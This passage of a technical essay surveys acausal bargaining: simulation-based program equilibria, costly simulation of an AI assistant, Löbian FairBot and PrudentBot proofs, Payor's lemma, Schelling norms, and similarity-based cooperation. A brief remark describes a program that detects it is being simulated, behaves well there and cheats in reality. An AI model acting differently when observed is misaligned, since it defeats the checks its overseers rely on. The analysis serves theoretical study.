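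*Robust program equilibrium* compares the ε-grounded program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The ε-grounded program simulates the rounds and acts only once. Because it responds to what its opponent does, extra spaces and other differences in the programs' text don't matter.

### Whether both programs have to simulate

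Oesterheld's program shows that mutual simulation is coherent, but not that a bargain requires it. His 2022 note proves that the ε-grounded program also cooperates with programs that never run their opponent but search for a proof that it will cooperate, so only one side in those pairs simulates the other.

Even two ε-grounded programs could skip most of the simulation. Filan finds it wasteful that they go back and forth about 1/*ε* times to reach a result that never varies. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a program could analyse the code, recognise the pattern, and pick the length of the chain of simulations at random without running them. In this case it could even skip the random choice and cooperate, since every chain ends in cooperation. A program that took this shortcut would be reasoning about its opponent without simulating it.

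The program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. The program could avoid this only by determining whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. A single simulation shows only what the opponent does against the program as it is, not the opponent's whole conditional policy. Asking what would happen if the program defected raises the familiar problem of supposing that a procedure returns something it does not return. Oesterheld thinks the loss may be acceptable when the opponent's author understands program games, because an opponent that seems to cooperate unconditionally could be part of a test. He would exploit an opponent whose author had probably made a mistake.

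Distant agents also lack the access to each other's source code that program games provide. Suppose an agent assigns probability *r* to her partner being an ε-grounded program, with *ε* = 0.05, that has an accurate copy of her, and otherwise expects it to defect. Her expected payoff is 3*r* if she always cooperates and 1.2*r* + (1 − *r*) if she always defects, so cooperating is better only when *r* is above about 0.36. A method for stopping the regress is therefore of little use to her unless she has evidence that the partner exists and has an accurate model of her.

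### Which deal, and with how many parties

Simulation can show that a partner would keep a deal, but it doesn't settle which deal the parties should make. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program games about the average payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. A set of these payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least as much as they could secure when all the others try to minimise their payoff. That minimum is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, so one player could cooperate every time while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8 respectively. The more generous player accepts this because the alternative is mutual defection. Two agents who each insist on the better side of this deal may both end up with 1, however well they simulate each other.

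Kovařík finds something similar when players can watch a joint simulation of their own situation, in which the simulated players watch another simulation, and so on. This setup is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly. Repeated games have many equilibria, some worse than those of the original game, so the simulations could in theory leave everyone worse off. Kovařík still expects them to help in practice, because each player would have to choose to take part.

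With three parties, the ε-grounded program can again run forever. Suppose it stops with probability *ε* and otherwise simulates both of the others. With *ε* = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process finishes only about 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below *ε*. If the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, the count is three. The program then simulates everyone, itself included, on shortened lists that begin one, two or three places later. A program whose count is zero acts without simulating anyone, so every branch stops at the same number.

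The shared list also helps the parties punish a defector together. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone, themselves included, or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 from one of them to the other. If all cooperate, each gets 6. Player 2 can get 11 by defecting, and still gets 8 if player 1 punishes it. Player 2's payoff falls to 5 only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 defects as well. Players 1 and 3 must therefore act together to deter player 2, and player 1 must know whether player 2 or player 3 defected first.

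With a shared list, programs of this kind can achieve any payoffs the folk theorem allows, provided that each player gets strictly more than its minimum. Without one, they can still enforce cooperation in this example, but Cooper and colleagues prove that in some games, simulation-based programs cannot achieve every payoff the theorem allows. A player can cheat occasionally, using private random numbers to decide when. The others simulate it with different random numbers, so one may find it cheating while another finds it cooperating, and they fail to punish it together.

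Agents with no causal contact would struggle to share a random list. They might all think of using the digits of some mathematical constant. But a program that received those digits with the first few missing could tell that it was in a simulation, and could behave well there and cheat in reality.

### Paying to simulate one side

All these programs simulate for free. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which only one player can simulate the other and must pay to do so. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of hiring an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. If she trusts it and it defects, it takes her savings and the profit. Bobble lets her see part of the assistant's code, and for $7,000 she can have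 a programmer simulate it and find out what it will do. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are these:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then trusts only a cooperator | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks away in every equilibrium, because Bobble is too likely to defect. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which she hires Bobble unless a simulation shows that it will defect. If Bobble never defected, Alice would save the $7,000 simulation fee and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would be tempted to defect. So each randomises. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected, so she is indifferent when it defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting it gets $150,000, but only when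 Alice trusts it blindly, so it is indifferent when she does that one time in six and simulates the other five. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000 compared with her walking away.

In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six at any cost between zero and $20,000, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The cost affects how often Bobble defects, which is only 2% of the time at $2,000. Above $20,000, Alice never simulates and again walks away. Being able to simulate makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because even when the cost is low there is another equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without checking.

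Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both sides in a class of games like this one if it uses few enough resources. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit first. The theorem also requires that whenever several responses are equally good for the simulator, they all give the simulated player the same payoff. In other games, simulation can do harm. Suppose two people could run a profitable business together, but one of them would have to protect the proceeds with a password. If the other could simulate that person choosing the password, the simulator could steal the money, so the business never starts. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never help the player being simulated.

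Alice's case shows that a deal may need only one simulation. Alice and Bobble know each other's payoffs, and Bobble never has to simulate her. This does not carry over directly to an exchange of favours, because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes the best response to what it learns. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the best response is to defect whatever the other player does, so a simulator of this kind would never give up any payoff to learn the other player's move. To reward cooperation, it needs a policy like the ε-grounded program's, which copies the other player even when defecting would bring a higher payoff.

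The results also depend on an accurate simulation and on the assistant being unable to tell that it is being simulated. Kovařík and colleagues warn that Bobble could supply false code or change the code afterwards. A distant partner cannot send false code, but the agent has no real code to check her model of the partner against.

### Whether anyone would run the simulations

Simulating a distant civilisation would presumably take a lot of computing power. In 2026, the researcher Tom Davidson argued in a forum post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, that there would still be buyers for the results. Our world appears to be just short of being able to bind itself to deals, so a simulation of it would show who ends up in power, what they value and whether they want to trade acausally. Even someone who ran the simulation for entertainment or social science could sell these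 results to neighbours who do trade acausally, who would then need to run fewer simulations themselves.

Commenters had doubts about this market. One pointed out that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. Another suggested that simulations made for entertainment would be skewed towards entertaining outcomes, so traders would offer less for the results. A third thought that neighbours engaged in ordinary trade might use the simulations to work out how to divide their gains.

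One commenter questioned whether acausal trade happens at all, because nobody can derive it from a decision theory without serious known flaws. The commenter added that decision theorists went half a century without considering ideas that now seem important, and that whoever simulates us may follow a theory that rejects such trade or may want nothing we have. One reply was that trade requires only some powerful agents to accept it, and that even causal decision theory can recommend it to an agent who may be in a simulation. Causal decision theory does so only if the agent cares about what happens outside the simulation or expects the simulator to reward her within it.

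The same sceptic also argued that there may be far too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all, so traders would have to simulate a sample and rely on statistics for the rest. A civilisation could receive favours from those that had never simulated it in particular, without giving anything back, and if enough did so, trade might collapse. The reply was that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average.

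We can infer little from that average about how often two civilisations simulate each other. Suppose there are a trillion civilisations and each simulates a million others at random. Each of those million has a one-in-a-million chance of simulating it back, so a civilisation can expect to share mutual simulation with about one other. If trade required mutual simulation, there would be very little trade.

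The reply also proposed a way round this, in which a civilisation could help those it simulates only if they help the ones they simulate. A civilisation then need not simulate the one that helps it. But to find out whether a simulated civilisation deserves help, its simulator would have to continue the simulation until that civilisation had run its own simulations and acted on them. Those simulations would contain civilisations running simulations in turn, so the regress would return unless some civilisations helped without checking, as the ε-grounded program does with probability *ε*.

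## The view that proofs about the other party can replace simulation

Two parties who each simulate the other's whole decision process will never finish, unless one of them sometimes acts without checking. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) proposes that each could instead write down an argument about the other, because an argument can refer to itself and still end. In Critch's example, humanity simulates a distant civilisation, which simulates humanity in turn, and so on. Humanity cares about animal welfare and the other civilisation cares about what it considers beautiful paperclips, so humanity could make some paperclips in return for the other side giving some animals happy lives. Critch accepts that the two might reach this deal through simulation, but thinks simulation is not the most efficient way to do so.

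Reasoning can also take far fewer steps than simulation. Consider a program that starts at 0, adds 3 for as long as the total is below 1,000, and then prints the total. Running it takes 334 additions. Most people can tell that it prints 1,002 without ever thinking of intermediate totals such as 501, as Critch remarks in the comments on a later post, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). An argument about a bargaining partner needs some mathematical logic, because the partner's choice, unlike this program's output, depends on what it expects of the agent.

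### What "provable" means

Peano arithmetic (PA) can express claims about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a suitable code turns any string into a number. Write ⊢ *x* for "PA proves *x*", and □*x* for the statement, in the language of PA, that a proof of *x* exists. The symbol □ can therefore appear inside a proof, while ⊢ describes PA from outside. Two rules connect them:

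- Necessitation: if ⊢ *x*, then ⊢ □*x*. If there is a proof, PA can verify that there is.
- Distributivity: ⊢ □(*x* → *y*) → (□*x* → □*y*). Anyone with a proof of "if *x* then *y*" and a proof of *x* can join them into a proof of *y*.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a surprising theorem: if ⊢ □*x* → *x*, then ⊢ *x*. In other words, PA can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true" only when it can also prove *x*. For example, if *x* is "0 = 1", then □*x* → *x* means that PA is consistent, and if PA proved that, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

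The usual proof constructs a sentence *s* equivalent to □*s* → *x*, or "if *s* is provable, then *x*". If *s* is provable, then so are □*s* → *x* and □*s*, and therefore *x*. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, which gives ⊢ □*s* → □*x*. Adding the assumption that ⊢ □*x* → *x* gives ⊢ □*s* → *x*. But □*s* → *x* is equivalent to *s*, so PA proves *s*. It follows that ⊢ □*s*, and therefore ⊢ *x*.

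### Two programs that look for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem to programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

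It is less clear what happens when two FairBots meet, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their instructions. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate. Let *a* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *b* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has five lines:

1. ⊢ (□*a* → *b*) and (□*b* → *a*). This follows from the code, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
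2. ⊢ (□*a* and □*b*) → (*a* and *b*), from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(*a* and *b*) → (□*a* and □*b*), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. ⊢ □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ *a* and *b*, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that each program cooperates, each program finds the proof about the other, and both cooperate. Neither has run the other.

The two programs cooperate because each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, not because Löb's theorem itself favours cooperation. Suppose each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated. The same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would then show that both defect.

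Two FairBots can cooperate without being identical. The earlier program compares its opponent's text with its own, so a single extra space makes it defect, but FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, provided that both sets include a common core strong enough for the argument. One set could even include the statement that PA is consistent while the other includes the statement that it is not.

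Like the ε-grounded program, FairBot cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against such an opponent. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs the added axiom to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against a defector only because PA contains no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA alone cannot prove that no such proof exists.

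With the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector), the two programs score as follows:

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can tell FairBot from an unconditional cooperator only by checking what its opponent does against some third program. If it checks only whether the opponent provably cooperates with it, it gets the same result for both.

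They defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of someone who has a cold. She would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, yet nobody thinks she should spread it in return. They add that this would change if the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly.

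### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem is not the only way to prove cooperation. Critch prefers a lemma that James Payor found: if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it by letting *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. He calls the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

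1. ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone.
2. ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. This follows from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □*x* → *x*. The group is trustworthy, by lines 2 and 3.
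5. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*). The group is verifiably trustworthy, by necessitation from line 4.
6. ⊢ *x*. The group cooperates, by lines 3 and 5.

The proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence like the *s* used to prove Löb's theorem. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch says it is a third as long as a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem, which takes about 18 lines.

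He applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system. Let *E* be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □*E* now mean that all three systems prove *E*. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □*E* → *E*. The lemma's premise, that *E* holds if all three systems prove □*E* → *E*, is therefore satisfied, so *E* follows. Unlike three ε-grounded programs, the agents need no shared list of random numbers.

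Payor describes the idea behind the lemma in the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation*. An agent looks at what her opponent is thinking, but assumes that whenever the opponent checks whether she cooperates, it finds that she does. A further comment gives the example of Alice, who sees that Bob's choice depends on what he expects of her. She stops there rather than think about Bob thinking about Alice thinking about Bob, because what Bob concludes about her depends on the choice she is now making. She therefore asks whether Bob would cooperate if she verifiably did. This is close to the reasoning LDT recommends in Newcomb's problem.

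One commenter worried that the rule makes agents cooperate too easily. Any statement that begins "if *E* is provable" is true whenever *E* is not provable, so an agent who proved that *E* is unprovable would cooperate for no good reason. The reply was that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system can never prove that *E* is unprovable. It can prove only that *E* has no proof up to a given length. The worry therefore still applies to agents with limited time. Suppose an agent cooperates if she can establish that a short proof of *E* would make *E* true. Given enough time, she could check every short string of symbols, find that none proves *E*, and cooperate with a defector. Her designer would have to set the limits so that she cannot complete this check.

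### Agents with limited time

FairBot as defined is not a practical program, because it searches forever if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues suggest giving it a maximum proof length, after which it defects. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that it is short enough for two such programs to find, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out that both would reach the limit and defect.

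Critch (2016) closed this gap with a version of Löb's theorem for limited resources (published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019). The theorem concerns statements about a number *k* and proofs whose length is within a limit that depends on *k*. Suppose the system proves, for every *k*, that a proof within the limit would make the statement true. If the limit grows faster than the logarithm of *k*, then the system proves the statement for every *k* above some threshold. Writing down *k* takes about log *k* symbols, and the proof for a particular *k* grows at roughly the same rate, so it fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

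Two FairBots with large enough limits therefore find their proofs and cooperate, even if they aren't copies of each other. If the limits are too low, both defect. A bounded version of Payor's lemma was still unfinished in 2023. Critch sketched one in the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation*, but said he had not yet worked out the details precisely. In his sketch, a short proof of the assumption gives a medium-length proof of cooperation.

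### What the method requires

Line 1 of the FairBot proof needs an accurate description of each program, because PA has to derive from it that the program cooperates if it finds a proof. The description may leave out almost everything else. Barasz and colleagues prove that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot respond only to an opponent's behaviour, not to how its code is written. An agent who knew for certain that her partner follows FairBot's rule would not need the partner's code, its memories or the history of its civilisation, so she would need much less information than a simulation would.

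The partner must also follow a suitable rule. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent who proves that her opponent cooperates can get a payoff of 5 by defecting, and a CDT agent would do so. A FairBot that foresaw this would find no proof that she cooperates, and both would defect. The same failure occurs in "agent simulates predictor", where the agent works out the forecast, treats it as settled, and takes both boxes. FairBot avoids the problem because its author programmed it to cooperate when it proves that its opponent cooperates. One commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation* dislikes the Löbian method for this reason, and would prefer agents who see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it.

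A program that can prove things about its opponent may still reward the wrong conduct. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. FairBot and PrudentBot do badly against it, and no program does best against every opponent. Proofs also do not settle which cooperative outcome to aim for when a game has several, so programs like FairBot still face a bargaining problem.

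Some games have no stable outcome for proof-based programs. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they choose differently. When people play it, each can toss a coin. But for any mixture of proof-based programs that one player picks from, the other can choose programs that win almost every time.

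Finding the proof may also take too much computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, far too many for a program to try them all. A programmer who knows the five-line argument could include it so that the program only has to check it, but the program would still have to establish line 1 from each new opponent's code. Searching that code for a particular string takes less computation. On AXRP, Filan described a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". A defector could include the same string, though Filan thought such tricks could be better than nothing when computing time is short.

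Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their reasons are that the exchange of source code is artificial and the computations are long.

### When neither party can inspect the other

Distant parties exchange no code, so the agent cannot derive line 1. She can still assume it and conclude that if her partner follows FairBot's rule and has an accurate description of her, both will cooperate. The proof makes this conditional certain, but it gives her no reason to believe that her partner meets both conditions.

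In the earlier exchange of favours, the agent's surplus is worth 1 to her and the partner's favour is worth 10. Let *r* be her probability that the partner follows the rule of giving if it can prove that she gives, and that it would find the proof. Otherwise she expects it to keep its surplus. Giving is then worth 10*r* and keeping is worth 1, so she should give when *r* is above 0.1. The partner must exist and follow this rule, have an accurate description of her, share enough of her axioms, and finish the proof in time. If she assigns each of these four conditions a probability of 0.5, given the ones before it, *r* is about 0.06 and she should keep her surplus. At 0.6 each, *r* is about 0.13 and she should give.

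An ordinary proof cannot take such probabilities into account. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) call reading the other's source code a "limiting case" of having some information about it, and a general theory would also have to cover partial information. Löb's theorem fails in some systems that assign probabilities to statements about themselves. Payor's lemma is more promising because it relies only on necessitation and distributivity. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presents a probabilistic version, but its author has since added a note standing by only "some of the core intuitions". LessWrong's entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes such a version as a possibility. A probabilistic version would let agents cooperate while uncertain about each other's code.

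### Whether simulation still has a use

Some of Critch's readers thought simulation might sometimes be worthwhile. One expected diminishing returns from both reasoning about partners and simulating them, so that a civilisation would do some of each. The same reader pointed out that simulations can affect CDT agents, who may give a favour if they think they could be the partner's simulation. A proof gives them no such reason, so a party who wants to deal with CDT agents has a reason to simulate some of them.

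Simulations also need not nest endlessly. When the simulated partner is about to run its own simulation, the simulator can insert a result stored from another run. The ε-grounded program does something similar when it cooperates without running its opponent. Another reader suggested roughly simulating the whole population of civilisations, much as one can predict a good deal about people from their economy without modelling each person.

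This is consistent with Critch's claim that simulation is not the *most* efficient method, but it weakens the contrast between simulations that never end and arguments that do. How much computation each method takes depends on what the agent already knows. If she has a short description of her partner's rule, a proof may take far less computation than a simulation. Without one, she may have to simulate something to find out what kinds of partners exist before she can use a proof to work out what they would do.

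A later reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agrees that acausal trade would mostly rely on abstract reasoning, and sees literal simulation mainly as a convenient toy model. But the reviewer is "very much unconvinced" that Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma is the right mathematics for it. Proof search is intractable, and nobody knows a natural way to extend the arguments far beyond FairBots in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer still expects that superrationality has some mathematical justification.

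### Schelling goodness

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that it is more efficient to work out what distant civilisations in general would value or tolerate than to work out deals between pairs of them. He suggests that these civilisations might share norms, such as obtaining consent before crossing another's boundaries, which they would find by reasoning, much as moral philosophers do.

*Schelling Goodness* develops the idea using Schelling points, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. These are answers that people choose because each expects the others to choose them. Two people who must meet in Paris without arranging a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks which answer very different civilisations would give to a moral question if all of them were trying to give the most common answer, and all knew this. For "Is stealing good or bad?", he argues as follows:

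1. There is a short, general case for a norm against stealing. Any group that plans ahead needs some stability in who controls its resources, and so does any group of groups.
2. The case for a norm in favour of stealing is much harder to make.
3. This difference is itself easy to notice.
4. Each civilisation can therefore expect the others to notice it and to answer "bad", which makes "bad" a still safer answer.

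In this argument, the parties start from what Critch calls the base case, a simple fact that each of them can find independently, when they reason about what others will say. Nobody simulates or inspects anyone, and the reasoning does not have to start from a particular partner's code.

However, a base case has to be common knowledge, and people easily misjudge what others find obvious. One reader, a longtime Parisian, would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, the answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. Another commenter, Wei Dai, imagined a civilisation of agents who all share one superintelligence's goals. They might take resources from one another whenever this saved time, and "stealing" might never come up as a moral question. Critch replied that he stipulates, for the thought experiment, that everyone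 is answering the same question, and does not assume that real civilisations try to.

A commenter also asked whether one could discover such norms by simulating a sample of agents. Critch agreed that this is possible in principle but expects it to be less efficient than reading and writing arguments. Another reader was puzzled that Critch considered simulation resource-intensive yet warned that whoever runs our world might shut it down. Critch replied that our world is more likely to be a "vivarium", an artificial world built as a home for new life, than a simulation of something that exists elsewhere. He added that others could write proofs about us without simulating us. He thinks this gives our conduct even more influence than simulation does, because "simulations are just a special case of proofs".

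Proofs can replace simulation in the sense that they can establish anything a run can, since a complete record of a program's run proves what the program outputs. But finding a proof isn't necessarily easier than running the program. If the program has no pattern that anyone can exploit, the shortest available proof may be the record of the run.

Critch also separates recognising a norm from following it. In some communities where he has lived, everyone would have named "premarital sex is bad" as the expected answer, although most people were having premarital sex. To bargain, an agent needs to know what her partner will do and whether that depends on what she does. Suppose she is certain that distant civilisations recognise mutually beneficial trade as good, but thinks that only 30% of them would give a favour, and that those would do so whatever she did. She still gains by keeping her surplus.

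## The view that similarity is enough, with no model of a particular partner

If two agents reason alike, each can treat her own choice as evidence about the other's, even if she knows almost nothing else about the other. Neither has to simulate the other or prove anything about the other's code. The idea comes from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between near-copies

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs of a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem, in which each player is to the other what the Predictor is to the agent. Lewis (1979) argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, because a Newcomb problem doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. It is enough that the agent gets her million only if some process that could have predicted her choice has a certain outcome, whether that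 process runs before, during or after her choice. Lewis thought a simulation was the best such process, but a similar person facing the same choice next door can take its place.

Hofstadter's 1983 argument for superrationality needs no Predictor either. Two people who are good at arithmetic will get the same answer to the same sum. Likewise, two logical thinkers in the same dilemma should reach the same answer, and if both know this, they only have to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. People who reason the same way may still act differently. In another of Hofstadter's examples, any of 20 people can win a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. Each should send one with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one arrives.

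Near-copies may sometimes choose differently. Take the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects). If *p* is the probability that the two choices match, then the options are worth

cooperate: 3*p*

defect: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

and an EDT agent cooperates when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.714. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 0.6, the figures are 1.8 and 2.6. The threshold in Newcomb's problem is only 0.5005 because the extra $1,000 is tiny compared with the million.

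Neither superrational player has simulated the other. Each reasons once, to make her own decision, so no regress arises. Their reason to cooperate also differs from that of players in a joint simulation, who, as Kovařík points out, cooperate because the opponent might observe them defecting. Superrational players expect nobody to observe them.

In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents know. One such difference is that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has to estimate *p* herself.

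### Whether resemblance is a reason to cooperate

A CDT agent defects even against an exact copy, since her choice has no effect on the copy's. Being unsure which twin she is doesn't change this, because cooperating benefits only the other twin in either case. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the possibility that she was the Predictor's simulation gave her a reason to one-box.

Neal also recommends defecting. In his version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and each can replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Sue may be a fairly good guide to what Alice will do, but she is just as good a guide to any other embezzler of the same type. Since nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular, Neal thinks the case resembles his impersonal problem, in which everyone's opaque box has the same contents.

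Cooperators can do better on average, he grants, if people come from different groups and meet only members of their own. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Group with 90% cooperators | Group with 10% cooperators | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of cooperators | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 |
| Average payoff of defectors | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.72 |

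If a player doesn't know which group she is in, she has a 0.82 probability of matching her partner, so under EDT she should cooperate. But defectors do better within each group, and she can't change groups by cooperating. Neal suspects that people who still dislike defection are reacting morally, even though the players are stipulated to care nothing for each other.

A related objection is that Alice could learn everything relevant from her own inclinations before she chooses. Ahmed replies that if she and Sue deliberate in the same way, Alice can't know what she will choose until she has finished deliberating, so her choice is still evidence about Sue's. Neal accepts that EDT and CDT therefore disagree here, but still sides with CDT.

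Logical decision theory (LDT) gives a better reason to treat near-copies differently from Neal's groups. An LDT agent cooperates if her partner follows the same decision procedure, but ignores a correlation that comes only from, say, similar schooling.

Even CDT can favour cooperation if the choice is made before the dilemma begins. *Anthropic decision theory* describes hypothetical "brands" that make everyone who bears them cooperate with one another. A CDT agent already in the dilemma would not take a brand. But a common ancestor of the players would want all of them to take it, and people able to bind themselves in advance could achieve the same result.

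### How alike two players have to be

Neal also calculates how much Alice's own choice should tell her about Sue's. Suppose that Alice starts with the knowledge she would have after watching 2*a* earlier embezzlers, half of whom cooperated. Her probability that Sue's choice matches hers is then

(*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1).

With Neal's sums of money, EDT recommends that an agent cooperate as long as she has the equivalent of fewer than about 1,000 observations. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probability of a match exceeds the required 5/7 only when *a* is below 2/3, which is less than one and a half observations. An agent who begins by thinking every proportion of cooperators equally likely has *a* = 1 and a 2/3 probability of a match, so she should defect. To cooperate, she needs a more specific reason than membership of the same population, such as a common design, to think that her partner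 reasons as she does.

An agent who reasons from similarity also has to know whom she resembles. Neal describes a voter who is both tolerant and conscientious and supports the liberal candidate. Tolerance tends to make people liberal, and conscientiousness tends to make them conservative. Her decision whether to vote is evidence only about what other conscientious people will do, and most of them support the conservative. Under EDT she should therefore stay at home, since her voting would be evidence of high conservative turnout. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. A defender of EDT could accept the conclusion, but the example shows that an agent's choice may be evidence about her opponents as well as her allies.

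### Players who can see how alike they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study games in which two players each submit a policy to act for them. Each policy receives a single number indicating how different the two policies are, but not the other policy's code.

In their simplest example, a policy cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than some threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. If both players set a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player lowers her threshold by a small amount *x*, her policy defects with probability 2*x*, but the other now defects with probability *x*. Her expected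 payoff is

3(1 − *x*) + 2*x* = 3 − *x*,

so she loses by the change. Raising her threshold doesn't help either, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It isn't the only one: the players may also share a lower threshold and cooperate less often, or always defect.

The main theorem is that a suitable measure of difference can support the same outcomes as full access to source code, which are all those that give each player at least her guaranteed minimum. A second theorem narrows the range for symmetric games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two players. If the measure treats the players alike, rates copies as most similar and reveals little about very different policies, then the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

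The researchers also trained neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −5 each for mutual defection. Networks that started from random settings generally ended up defecting. Networks that were first trained to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents settled on partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

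*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops a related theory to explain how language models behave when told how similar they are. A player who considers changing her strategy assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep their current strategy. When *b* is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In some games, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once *b* is above 1/2 or 2/3.

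A CDT agent is willing to submit one of Oesterheld and colleagues' threshold policies, because her choice of policy affects the similarity number that the other policy receives. This causal effect limits what their theorems imply about acausal bargaining. Someone has to measure the similarity and report it truthfully, or the players must be able to see, for example, that their policies came from the same code. Distant agents would have to estimate their similarity without any such signal.

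### Cooperation across a large universe

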